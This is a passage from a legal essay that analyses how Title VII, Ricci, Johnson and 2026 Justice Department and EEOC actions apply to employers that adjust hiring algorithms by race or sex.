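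Her argument is convincing for decisions a developer makes before training any model, but weaker once a model exists. Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that anyone with access to an algorithm can run it again on the same people and test what changes. They cite a study in which large language models assessed about 361,000 résumés over 500 rounds and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. They want to help applicants who bring disparate-impact claims, but a white or male applicant could use the same method to challenge a race- or sex-aware model.

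If a company replaces a working model because it passes too few Black applicants, the company can run both models on the next group of applicants and see who passes only under the old one. The company would presumably have kept using the old model, even though it was not the correct one, so a court would not have to consider every model someone might have built.

Pauline Kim could reply that nobody was entitled to benefit from the old model's mistakes. That is a good answer to a claim of entitlement, but a Title VII plaintiff does not need to have been entitled to the job. He also need not prove that he would have passed under a different model, because section 703(m) requires only that race was a motivating factor. Kim describes this way of proving causation but does not pursue it in her discussion of competing models.

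Kim would say that a developer's interest in race is too remote from any particular rejection to count as discrimination. This is plausible when the developer has only chosen a fairer outcome for the model to predict, but much less so when the model takes the applicant's own race as an input.

### How Salem, Desai and Gupta read the two cases

Salem and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about screening, but they say an employer should first check whether women or minorities are underrepresented in its workforce and whether its existing screen passes too few of them. If so, they argue, *Ricci* does not stop it from building a bias-aware replacement.

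Salem and colleagues read the Court as objecting to New Haven's decision because it came after the test and created what the law professor Richard Primus calls "visible victims," the firefighters who had studied and passed. A developer designs a screening tool beforehand, when the employer is not hiring or promoting anyone, and applicants cannot study for it as the firefighters studied for their exam. Salem and colleagues also rely on Kennedy's remarks about designing a fair test, and conclude that a developer may watch whom its tool selects over time and adjust it to produce a more representative group of qualified candidates.

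They then cite *Johnson*, where the agency's choice did not upset any firmly rooted expectation. By extension, they argue, an employer should be able to consider membership in a protected class as one part of an overall assessment at the screening stage, as long as everyone who passes then competes on the same terms.

Kim agrees with Salem and colleagues about *Ricci*, which she reads as protecting particular firefighters who had relied on the city's announced plan. But the argument from *Johnson* serves a different purpose from hers. The agency in *Johnson* had openly considered sex, and Johnson's weak claim to the post helped to justify this under a valid plan, not to show that sex had played no part. An employer that relies on *Johnson* is therefore using the affirmative action defense that Kim says many developers do not need. The employer also needs an imbalance that supports a plan,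 a requirement reflected in the first step of Salem and colleagues' own procedure.

### What Kennedy's remarks on design can support

Both versions of the argument rely on Kennedy's short passage about designing tests, which was not part of the holding. That passage, together with his approval of the oversampling, supports collecting better training data, but it gives much less support to training ten models and picking the one with the smallest racial gap.

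The line between designing a test in advance and changing it afterward is also less clear for software than for an exam. New Haven gave its tests once, while a company may run a screening tool every week. If the developer adjusts the tool after watching whom it selects, as Salem and colleagues suggest, each change comes after some applicants have been screened and before others are. The later applicants lose no result they had already earned, so the change is more like Buffalo's new police exam than New Haven's discarded one. But the developer already knows which groups the old version favored, so it cannot claim to have designed the new one without knowing the results.

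### Screening as an early step

Salem and colleagues claim that screening decides no job, but this is true only for the people who pass. For everyone else, screening is the employer's final decision. Section 703(a) also forbids employers to classify applicants by race or sex in ways that tend to deprive them of job opportunities, so it covers earlier stages of hiring as well as the final choice. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not defend an early test that had a disparate impact by showing that its final promotions were balanced.

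Salem and colleagues focus on screening because, they argue, later efforts to reduce bias become "empty theater" if the employer has not chosen the pool fairly. But if exclusion from the pool seriously harms a woman whom a biased tool underrates, it is hard to call it harmless to a man who loses his place because of his sex.

The comparison with *Johnson* has a similar weakness. The director could have chosen Johnson, whereas an applicant whom the software rejects may never have a person read his file. The applicant does bear a lighter burden than Johnson did, since he loses only a chance at an interview, but that does not show that the employer ignored race or sex.

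Some applicants can also prepare for a screen. People study for programming tests, which Salem and colleagues list among the data an employer might use. Their claim fits a tool that reads old résumés better than one that gives applicants a task.

### Group membership when the tool compares people

The error ranges that Salem and colleagues propose may be wider for a group with fewer people in the training data. A man and a woman with the same score could therefore get different results when compared with the same rival. The developer writes the formula in advance, but the software applies it to each applicant according to sex. A developer could also write a rule in advance that adds five points to every woman's score, and few lawyers would call that design neutral.

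They reply that the method sets no quota and does not always favor the same side. Using made-up data, they show that it can make the selected group either more or less representative. This answers a charge of racial or sexual balancing, but not a complaint from a person who would have passed if the software had treated him as a member of the other sex.

They also describe versions that avoid the problem. A developer can base the ranges on clusters of similar applicants without using protected class, or give everyone a range of the same width. On Kim's reasoning, these would be much easier to defend than the group-based version, which belongs with the uses of race at the scoring stage that she considers legally uncertain.

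### A duty to look for fairer models

Recent work on disparate impact gives the view some support. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an employer can hardly call its model necessary if an equally effective one with less disparate effect is available. It proposes that courts ask whether the employer made a reasonable search. If the employer found a fairer model and rejected it, that might be evidence against the employer. Even after a reasonable search, an applicant could point to a better model that the employer had missed. King and Wang (2024) likewise argue that federal guidelines require employers to consider less discriminatory models.

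If an employer can lose a lawsuit for refusing a fairer model, it must be able to compare models by their racial effects, and it would be strange if that comparison violated Title VII. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, the dilemma between disparate treatment and disparate impact is "more apparent than real," because employers must abandon a practice that has a disparate impact and no business justification.

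This reasoning covers an employer that adopts a fairer model that works equally well, or replaces a model it cannot justify, but not one that gives up a justified model for a less accurate one. Another limit is constitutional, since Justice Scalia thought in *Ricci* that the same conflict might invalidate disparate-impact law itself. The 2024 article expressed hope that the EEOC would spell out what a reasonable search requires, but the agency has since moved to withdraw its guidance on disparate impact.

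### The newest objection

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, doubt that the current Supreme Court would accept Kim's distinction. They imagine an employer that finds its model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. To narrow the gap, the employer retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate one. They think a court could treat either response as discrimination under *Ricci*'s reasoning. They would regret that result, and they acknowledge that a court could instead confine *Ricci* to its facts.

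Their concern comes mainly from *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026. The Court narrowed when the Voting Rights Act calls for drawing election districts by race, and told judges to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, a majority referred in an unsigned order to "our colorblind Constitution." In 2022, Kim thought the Court was unlikely to subject every form of race consciousness to strict scrutiny. It still has not, and *Callais* does not change Title VII, but the Court's language gives her less reason for confidence.

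The less accurate model in Banks and colleagues' example is also the hardest case for Kim's own argument. She uses "bias" for any racial gap, whatever its cause. If the gap comes from prejudiced ratings or missing records, a developer who removes it is correcting an error, and nobody had a right to benefit from the error. But the developer has no such error to correct when an accurate model reflects real differences in schooling or experience. It may still have good moral reasons to narrow the gap, but it would be giving up accuracy for the sake of the racial result, and a white applicant who loses out could argue this in court. Banks and colleagues expect such conflicts to become more common as models improve, because a better model may also pick up more of the existing inequality.

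## The view that a race- or sex-aware algorithm can be a lawful affirmative action plan

An employer that accepts a less accurate model to narrow a racial gap will find it hard to argue that it didn't consider race. It could instead admit that it used race and defend the choice as affirmative action. Jason Bent, a law professor at Stetson University, argues for this defense in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*. He thinks that a court would probably find disparate treatment in an algorithm that uses race, but that an affirmative action plan meeting the conditions of *Weber* and *Johnson* could justify it.

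### Why the employer would need a defense

Bent imagines an employer that lets software choose whom to hire. Tests on sample data suggest that the software will pick too few minority applicants, so the employer adds a fairness constraint before using it. The constraint limits the software to models that meet some condition, such as a pass rate for Black applicants of at least four-fifths of the white rate, and the software uses whichever of these best predicts who will be a good employee. A rejected white applicant then sues.

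Bent expects a court to find intent, as in *Ricci*, because a person told the software to take race into account. The plaintiff may also find causation easy to prove, by running the program without the constraint to see whether they pass. The plaintiff's main difficulty is getting the code and data, which the employer will probably not hand over until a lawsuit is well under way.

Pauline Kim argued in earlier articles that nobody has a right to the continued use of a particular model. Bent agrees that an employer may drop a biased algorithm, but he thinks repairing one with a constraint is different, because the employer then uses race to calculate who gets the job. On his reading, Justice Kennedy's remarks about designing a fair test cover changes that apply to everyone, such as giving an oral exam more weight, but may not cover methods that use race.

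Bent doubts that the strong-basis-in-evidence defense from *Ricci* would usually be available, so he turns to affirmative action. He relies on the Second Circuit's distinction between rules for future selections and changes to results the employer has already seen. The employer he describes adds the constraint before screening anyone, and the constraint benefits a whole group, so he argues that *Johnson* should govern.

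The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the State Department case is less helpful to Bent. The court limited *Ricci* to employers that act to avoid or remedy a disparate impact, and the employer Bent describes adds the constraint because it expects a disparate impact. To be safe under both approaches, an employer would need to show that it wanted to open a segregated job to the excluded group. Its workforce would provide more of the evidence for that than its software.

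### *Johnson*'s conditions applied to software

Suppose a company uses a screening algorithm to choose which applicants for technician jobs to interview. The algorithm passes 80 of 400 men and 24 of 200 women. The company wants to give women's scores extra weight, or to constrain the model to bring the pass rates closer together.

An employer defending such an algorithm as affirmative action first needs a plan. Bent notes that *Weber* and *Johnson* never define one, and he argues that a fairness constraint resembles the hiring goals in those cases. The employer would still be wise to record separately what imbalance the constraint corrects and when it should end, because the code doesn't include this information. A vendor that builds the same constraint into every client's software may sell it to both a trucking company with few women and a hospital where most of the staff are women, and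 only the trucking company could point to an imbalance.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), an employer checking for a manifest imbalance may compare its workforce with the area's whole labor force only for training programs and for jobs that need no special expertise. For jobs that need special training, the comparison is with people in the area who have that training. Neither comparison uses pass rates. For example, if women make up 20% of the area's trained technicians and 19% of the company's, there is no manifest imbalance, even though women are about half of all workers.

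Bent sees this as the biggest obstacle. A technology company with very few women in technical jobs could probably meet the condition, but an employer with a balanced workforce could not, even if its new software were about to undo that balance. He therefore proposes changing the law so that an employer could adjust a procedure's design by race or sex before establishing it, if the unadjusted version would probably produce a disparity large enough to begin a discrimination case. He found support in EEOC guidelines from 1979, which allowed affirmative action in response to a "potential adverse impact" from a practice the employer was only considering. However, the EEOC (2026) voted in June to rescind them. His proposal also ties the plan more closely to disparate impact, which makes the plan harder to distinguish from what New Haven did.

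**No quota.** Santa Clara's plan described its goals as aspirations, and a supervisor who missed one broke no rule. A constraint is stricter, since the software discards every model that fails it. Bent acknowledges that a rule requiring certain pass rates invites comparison with a quota. A developer can come closer to Santa Clara's goals by using a penalty instead, which lowers a model's rating as the gap in pass rates between groups grows but allows some gap when closing it would reduce accuracy too much. *Weber* allowed Kaiser to reserve half its training places for Black workers, so a quota does not automatically make a plan unlawful under that decision, but few lawyers would want to rely on it today.

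Bent thinks hiring and promotion software will readily meet the condition that a plan not bar others, because men can still pass and the constraint is only one component of the algorithm. He makes an exception for a strict equal-rates rule used to decide whom to dismiss.

If the company can interview only 104 people, as before, equal pass rates would mean interviewing about 35 women and 69 men. Eleven men would lose their places, which is under 3% of the men who applied but about 14% of those who had passed. A company that can interview more people could avoid this burden on men by adding women without removing any men.

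In *Johnson*, Justice Brennan accepted Santa Clara's plan without an end date because it aimed to attain a balanced workforce, not to maintain one. But he wrote that a plan setting aside a specific number of positions may need an explicit promise that it is temporary.

A constraint on pass rates fits this condition badly because, unlike Kaiser's preference, it has no built-in stopping point. It continues to operate each time the company retrains the model, however many women the company has already hired. Bent replies that the constraint helps the employer attain fair results from its procedure, and that employers should keep checking whether they still need it. But an employer that uses the constraint indefinitely to attain fair results is in effect maintaining a balance. The employer would do better to tie the constraint to the share of women in the job and give it an expiry date. It could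 also test an unconstrained version of the model at each retraining and drop the constraint once that version shows no gap in pass rates.

### Can a fixed weight be one factor among several?

Brennan approved of Santa Clara's "moderate, flexible, case-by-case approach," in which sex was one of numerous factors. If a screening algorithm added five points to every woman's score, sex would be one input among perhaps two hundred, but nobody would consider whether it should count for a particular applicant.

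There is a reasonable case for the fixed weight. According to director James Graebner, Diane Joyce might not have got the job if the gap in experience had been wider. A five-point bonus is limited in a similar way, because it can change the order of two candidates only when they are within five points of each other. Anyone with the formula can also see how large the preference is, whereas nobody can say how much weight Graebner gave to Joyce's sex. The software also treats experience just as mechanically as sex.

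The main objection is that Brennan compared Santa Clara's plan to Harvard's admissions system because in both, someone weighed whole candidates against each other. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave every applicant from an underrepresented minority 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. On the same day, it upheld the admissions program at the university's law school, where staff read each file individually. Neither was a Title VII case, and the Court's 2023 decision against Harvard has left little of the law school ruling. But a judge deciding what counts as a "plus" under *Johnson* would probably still look at the two Michigan cases, and they count against a fixed bonus.

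In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency*, O'Connor (1987) objected to plans that prefer people "automatically and blindly." A small bonus for race or sex is automatic, but it doesn't help an applicant who scores far below the cutoff. The size of the bonus matters more than the number of other inputs, because a model can have two hundred inputs and give almost no weight to most of them. The spread of scores also matters, because a five-point bonus will decide many cases if half the applicants score within five points of the cutoff.

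A modest weight therefore satisfies Brennan's concern that sex should not override large differences between candidates, but not his concern that someone should exercise judgment. The company could get closer to *Johnson* by having the software identify applicants near the cutoff and asking a recruiter to compare them with the plan in mind, though this would take up some of the time the software was meant to save. Even a valid plan must comply with the score-adjustment ban, which is a separate obstacle to any bonus.

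### Four levels of proof

How much evidence the company needs before acting depends on the standard a court applies. A prima facie case, in the second row, has enough evidence to win unless the employer answers it.

| Standard | Source | What the employer must be able to point to |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest imbalance | *Johnson*, majority | A marked shortage of the group in a traditionally segregated job |
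| Firm basis | *Johnson*, O'Connor | A disparity large enough for a prima facie case that the employer regularly discriminates |
| Strong basis in evidence | *Ricci* | Solid grounds to expect to lose a disparate-impact suit, allowing for the employer's defenses |
| Specific past discrimination | Constitutional cases on race | Identified discrimination that broke the law |

**Manifest imbalance.** The technician screen passes 20% of men and 12% of women, but these rates don't show how many women the company already employs as technicians. Suppose it has 300 technicians, 30 of them women, and women make up 30% of the area's trained technicians. It would then have 60 fewer women than the 90 expected from their share of the pool, which is a marked imbalance. If 95 of its technicians were already women, the same pass rates would not justify a plan under *Johnson*.

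Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that companies with at least 100 employees must count their workers by sex and race each year in ten broad job categories. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending this requirement. A company can still keep its own count, and would need one anyway to support an affirmative action plan, because a broad category can hide a shortage in one of the jobs it covers. The company would also need figures on trained people in the area and some evidence that the job was traditionally segregated.

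Brennan set this standard low deliberately. He wrote that if Kaiser had needed a prima facie case, it would have had to compare its Black craft workers with the trained Black craft workers nearby, and both numbers were tiny. The industries that had excluded Black workers most effectively would then have been unable to correct that exclusion. O'Connor thought Kaiser's plan would have met even her stricter standard. She considered the whole labor force the right comparison because Black workers had been excluded when they tried to join the craft unions.

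**A disparity strong enough for a prima facie case.** The pass rates matter here. The women's rate is 0.6 of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold. A second common check is whether chance could explain the gap. Across both groups, 104 of 600 applicants passed, or 17.3%. If sex made no difference, the gap between two groups of this size would typically vary by about 3.3 percentage points by chance (the standard error). The actual gap is 8 points, about 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1.5% of the time.

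In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspicious. The disparity in the technician screen is between two and three standard deviations, so it would probably support a prima facie disparate-impact case, but it is not overwhelming evidence.

The two checks can disagree, because the four-fifths ratio doesn't depend on the number of applicants. With half as many applicants and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would shrink to 1.7 standard errors. If a large employer passed 20% of 8,000 men and 18% of 4,000 women, the ratio would be 0.9, well above four-fifths, but the gap would be 2.6 standard errors.

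The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes the EEOC's plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Rescinding them would remove the four-fifths rule but not the calculation of standard errors. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

This evidence would satisfy Bent's proposed test, which accepts a prima facie case of disparate impact, but it would not clearly satisfy O'Connor's, which requires signs of systematic discrimination by the employer. The gap in the technician screen might arise because a smaller share of the women who applied had a required license, so the company would need to compare men and women with similar qualifications and look at whom it had actually hired.

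New Haven's ratios were all below 0.6 and did not amount to a strong basis in evidence, so the technician company's ratio can't be enough on its own either. The company must also have grounds to expect that it would lose on job-relatedness or on less discriminatory alternatives.

Bent thinks most employers would fail here, because a model designed to find whatever predicts good employees is arguably job related by its nature. Adding a constraint also usually makes the model less accurate, so the constrained version may not be equally good. Neither point holds in every case. Bent cites the lawyers Allan King and Marko Mrkonich, who object that the job-relatedness requirement would be circular if any correlation with performance satisfied it. The model may also have learned from biased ratings, or an equally accurate model may have a smaller gap between groups.

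The company therefore needs a validation study and a search for alternatives. If a sound study found that the scores hardly predict how well technicians repair equipment, or that a second model predicts this just as well and has a ratio of 0.85, that result could supply much of the missing evidence. In the second case, the company could adopt the second model instead of adding points to anyone's score.

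The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would make this standard harder to meet. As an article on Mondaq explains, the opinion rejects the Uniform Guidelines' requirement of formal validation studies after a finding of adverse impact. Employers could then defeat disparate-impact suits more easily, so they would find it harder to show that they expected to lose one.

In its 2023 decision against Harvard, the Supreme Court said that a remedial use of race must respond to specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Justice O'Connor had earlier relied on the Court's statement in *Wygant* that discrimination by society in general is "too amorphous" a basis for a racial remedy.

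The pass rates of a new screening tool are not evidence of this kind. The company would need to know who had discriminated, in which jobs and when. The tool's training data might help. If managers had consistently rated women lower than men who repaired just as much equipment, and the model had learned from those ratings, the records would point to past discrimination and explain the gap in pass rates.

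This standard comes from cases about race and applies only to public employers. Courts are somewhat less strict when a government distinguishes by sex, so even a public agency with these figures might not have to meet the standard, though a city that wanted to adjust its screen by race probably would.

### How an audit can hurt the employer

To justify a plan, the company has to collect evidence that women are doing badly, which women it rejected can then use to sue. Brennan gave this as a reason for his lower standard, writing that a company concerned with profit would be unlikely to adopt a plan if it first had to compile evidence against itself.

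The danger is modest at the first level, because an unbalanced workforce doesn't by itself violate Title VII. The danger grows at each later level. To meet *Ricci*'s standard, the technician company would have to argue that its own screen was probably unlawful, after using it to reject 176 women. If women had passed at the men's rate, 16 more would have reached an interview. At the fourth level, the employer would be documenting the kind of discrimination that people sue over.

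Ogletree Deakins points out that adverse-impact data can also help to prove intentional discrimination, although lawyers often associate such analysis with disparate-impact suits. If the company sees the gap, finds a fairer model that works as well and keeps the old one, a rejected woman may argue that it refused an alternative, or even that it wanted the result. If it changes the model, a rejected man can use the audit report to show that it acted because of sex.

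The company also cannot easily keep the audit secret. It can have its lawyers commission the work so that the results stay confidential, but if it relies on the audit in court, it generally has to show the results to the other side.

Auditing before launch reduces the risk. The employer in Bent's example tests its design on sample data before the new tool has rejected anyone, so any change comes before applicants have results to lose. The protection is incomplete if the sample consists of the employer's own past applicants, because the test may reveal how the employer treated them. It also ends once the employer starts using the tool, and a responsible employer will want to check the results again after that.

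## The view that no candidate may be judged by race or sex

Kim would let a developer consider race while designing an algorithm, and Bent would let an employer use race under an affirmative action plan. On a third view, both are unlawful, since Title VII forbids employers from treating any individual worse because of race or sex, no matter how early they do so, how little the candidate loses or whether the candidate had any claim to the job. Justice Scalia argued for this view in his *Johnson* dissent. In 2026 the Justice Department and the EEOC adopted much of it.

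### The argument from "any individual"

Section 703(a) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire "any individual" because of "such individual's" race or sex. It doesn't mention expectations, plans or burdens. Suppose a screening algorithm adds five points to every woman's score, and a man misses the cutoff by two points. He would have made the cutoff if he were a woman, so he lost the interview because of his sex. He may have had no good reason to expect an interview, but the same is true of most job applicants.

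The argument looks stronger if the facts of *Johnson* are reversed. Suppose the director in Santa Clara had passed over Diane Joyce because she was a woman. The agency could truthfully have said that seven people were eligible, that the director could choose any of them, and that she kept her old job at the same pay. No court would have accepted that defense. The statute protects Johnson and Joyce in the same words, so it is hard to see why his weak claim to the post should count against him.

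Defenders of *Johnson* can answer that a candidate's weak claim to the job was not enough by itself to justify a preference. The agency also needed a valid plan to correct an imbalance, and no such plan could have favored men when all 238 skilled craft workers were men. The candidate's expectation only limits what a valid plan may do. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a plan can justify a preference at all, and expectations matter only if it can.

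The Supreme Court read Title VII as protecting individuals even before it decided *Weber*. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), it struck down a pension plan that took larger contributions from women because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but many women die younger than many men. In *Bostock*, Justice Gorsuch added that an employer can't excuse its treatment of one woman by showing that it treats men as a group just as badly. This reading raises a problem for software that equalizes pass rates, because the software may pass 17% of men and 17% of women and still reject a man it would have passed if he were a woman.

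### Three recent Supreme Court decisions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. North Carolina is a public university, so the equal protection clause applied to it directly. Harvard is private but takes federal money, so it falls under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which the Court reads as setting the same standard. The majority objected that the programs had no logical end point and used overbroad categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic." It also reasoned that when places are limited, favoring some applicants disadvantages others. The same is true when an employer has a limited number of interviews to offer.

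*SFFA* was about student admissions, and the Court did not interpret Title VII. Justice Gorsuch came closest, in a concurrence that only Justice Thomas joined. He argued that Title VI forbids treating a person worse even partly because of race, whatever the motive, and he pointed to the similar wording of Title VII. If he is right, an employer's wish to open a segregated job to Black workers can't justify a preference for them.

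*Ames* (2025) did interpret Title VII. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that Ohio's youth corrections agency had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that extra requirement and sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had discriminated.

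The agency in *Ames* had no affirmative action plan to defend, so the Court had no need to reconsider *Johnson*. A rule that everyone faces the same burden of proof doesn't settle whether a valid plan counts as discrimination. But *Ames* makes *Johnson* look more isolated, because *Johnson* allows plans only for groups that employers once excluded.

The third decision, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), is about voting. According to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the Court held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act creates liability only when the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Challengers who propose a different election map must show that it would meet all the state's legitimate goals just as well. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought this burden was comparable to requiring evidence of discriminatory intent.

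*Callais* decided nothing about employers. The Department also describes the part of the Voting Rights Act at issue as vague, which gave the Court room to reinterpret it. Title VII gives courts less room, because in 1991 Congress wrote the steps of a disparate-impact case into the statute.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law means. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, it relied on all three decisions to argue that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional.

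The paper uses New Haven's dilemma in *Ricci* to show how disparate-impact law pushes employers to decide by race. Like Scalia in that case, it concludes that the government may not push others to do what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do. In a footnote, it acknowledges that New Haven lost because the city had no strong basis for expecting liability. It treats this as further evidence of the pressure, since the city acted on race even though it would probably have won a disparate-impact suit.

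That fairly describes how New Haven behaved. But Justice Kennedy responded by telling employers not to act on thin evidence, and he left disparate-impact law in place. An employer that follows his standard has much less reason to panic than New Haven did.

The Department also says that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. That position would rule out most of what Kim defends. Under that position, a developer who reweights the training data so that more Black applicants pass would be discriminating against the people who lose their places, even though the finished model never receives anyone's race.

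The support for this is thin. The Department cites *Callais* and Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. The school had dropped its entrance exam and begun drawing students from more middle schools, hoping for a more diverse student body, and an appeals court had upheld the change. The Supreme Court's refusal left the school's victory in place, though it is not a ruling. The Department also does not discuss Kennedy's remarks in *Ricci* on designing a fair test.

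The Department says disparate-impact law can remain valid only as a way of detecting hidden intent to discriminate, and it sets three limits to confine the law to that purpose.

The first is the loose reading of business necessity, under which any rational business reason is enough. The Department reasons that an employer with a plausible business reason probably has no hidden racial one.

The second concerns causation. From the first court filing onward, the applicant must show that one particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not. This would be a serious obstacle for an applicant rejected by software, because she has to describe what the software did before she can make the employer hand over any information about it.

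The third concerns alternatives. The employer wins if it is reasonably debatable whether the applicant's proposed alternative works as well and costs as little. So an applicant who found a model with half the racial gap but slightly lower accuracy would probably lose. But an employer that refuses an alternative with no drawbacks looks as though it wanted the disparity.

This last limit fits poorly with the rest of the opinion. An employer that avoids liability by adopting an equally good model with a smaller racial gap has chosen a model by its racial effects, which the Department elsewhere calls discrimination. The Department can't easily drop the step, because it is in the text of the statute.

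*Griggs* is another difficulty for this view, because the workers won without proving intent. The Department replies that the facts suggested intent anyway, since the company introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The suspicion is reasonable, but Chief Justice Burger did not rely on it.

The Department is more cautious about *Weber* and *Johnson*. It writes that "some might argue" that the Court allowed affirmative action plans at a time when it paid too little attention to statutory text, that the plans conflict with the logic of *Ames*, and that *SFFA* has fatally undercut them. It does not adopt this argument. It claims more firmly that a decision based on race is lawful only as a remedy for specific past discrimination. Many plans modeled on *Johnson* would fail that standard, since Justice Brennan did not require an employer to have discriminated. But that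 is the constitutional standard, which does not bind private companies.

### The end of the EEOC's guidelines

The opinion also condemned the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which set out when employers could adopt a plan. The agency voted on June 29 to rescind them, and the rescission took effect on July 6, when the Federal Register published it. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, reports that the agency found the guidelines contrary to Title VII's text and objected that they protected only plans for women and minorities. The agency also said that the guidelines lacked Supreme Court support when they first appeared, which is true, since *Weber* came several months later. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that Title VII's protections "apply equally to all American workers."

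Employers lost a defense when the EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines. Section 713(b) of Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretation of the law, so an employer with a written, dated plan that followed the guidelines could invoke the defense if someone challenged the plan. Paretti and Goldstein explain in *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action* (2026) that employers can no longer gain this protection by following the guidelines. They can still use the defense for what they did before the rescission.

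Losing the defense may matter little in practice, since the EEOC said it could not find any court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer. Still, if an employer built its plan into software, having launched the software before the defense ended may not protect it. If a company launched a sex-aware screen in May 2026 and was still using it in August, a man it rejected in August could argue that the rejection was a new action, taken after the defense ended.

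Neither the EEOC nor the Justice Department has said outright that *Johnson* is no longer good law. The EEOC declined to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* still are, and left that question to the Justice Department, which had only said what some might argue.

### Whether *Johnson* is still good law

As of July 2026, both decisions were still binding. *EEOC Rescinds Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidance* (Zheliabovskii, 2026), published by the human resources association SHRM, states that they remain so unless the Supreme Court revisits them. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Husch Blackwell, likewise states that only the Supreme Court can decide otherwise. Lawyers disagree about which parts of the government the Justice Department's opinion binds, though neither of the two articles cited here treats it as binding on judges. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death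 of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding every federal agency.

It is much less certain whether *Johnson* would survive a challenge in the Supreme Court. Brennan put the statute's purpose ahead of its wording, which the present Court rarely does, and after *SFFA* his comparison with Harvard no longer supports his conclusion. But the Court is usually slower to overturn a reading of a statute than a reading of the Constitution, because Congress can correct a misread statute by amending it. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, four years after *Johnson*, it provided that the amendments would not affect affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law." This suggests that Congress was content to leave *Johnson* alone, though it did not specify which affirmative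 action was lawful.

An employer that relies on *Johnson* today should therefore win in the lower courts if its plan is sound, but it could still lose if the Supreme Court overrules *Johnson*. When the Court overrules a precedent in a civil case, the new rule normally applies to suits already under way, so a court could find in 2029 that a company broke the law in 2026, even though it followed *Johnson* at the time.

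Disparate-impact law now has more defenders than *Johnson* does. On July 1, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply to the Justice Department. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that Title VII's text was never only about motive, because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Department relies on Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. They also say that *Callais* arose from deliberate racial districting and has no bearing on employment, and that the Department offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers to decide by race.

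The points about the text and the concurrence are strong. The complaint about evidence is weaker, because New Haven did discard its test results partly out of fear of a lawsuit, though one city's decision doesn't show what employers generally do. Even if all these points are right, a court could leave disparate-impact law exactly as it is and still reject *Johnson* by holding that no affirmative action plan justifies a preference.

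The former officials especially worry that the Department's reading would let employers use screening software that nobody has properly tested. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

They advise employers to keep auditing even though the federal government has lost interest. Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which go further. But a company that audits and then adjusts its model by race may draw federal scrutiny, so the advice to keep testing is easier to follow than any advice about what to do with the results.

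### Ho and Xiang's prediction

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, want methods for correcting biased algorithms to survive in court, but think courts will probably take the strict view and treat most of them as racial classification. They write mainly about government agencies and the Constitution, but note that much of the law under Title VII is similar.

Ho and Xiang's first example is a lender that sets separate credit-score cutoffs for two racial groups, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. Computer scientists call this equal opportunity. Ho and Xiang see no practical difference between this approach and the University of Michigan's 20 points.

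On this view, neither a good motive nor evenhandedness would justify judging candidates by race or sex. Seattle used race as a tiebreaker for places in popular high schools when a school's racial balance was more than 10 percentage points away from the district's. The tiebreaker could favor white or nonwhite students, depending on the school. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2007. That ruling weakens the case made by Salem and colleagues, who defend their error ranges partly on the ground that the ranges don't always favor the same side.

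Accuracy may not support this view either. Ho and Xiang give an example much like the one Kim borrows about finance degrees. Minority students have felt alienated in elective computer science courses and taken fewer of them, so course counts are a weak sign of their ability, though a useful one for everyone else. A model given each applicant's group would be more accurate than one that wasn't, and it would pass more of the strong minority candidates.

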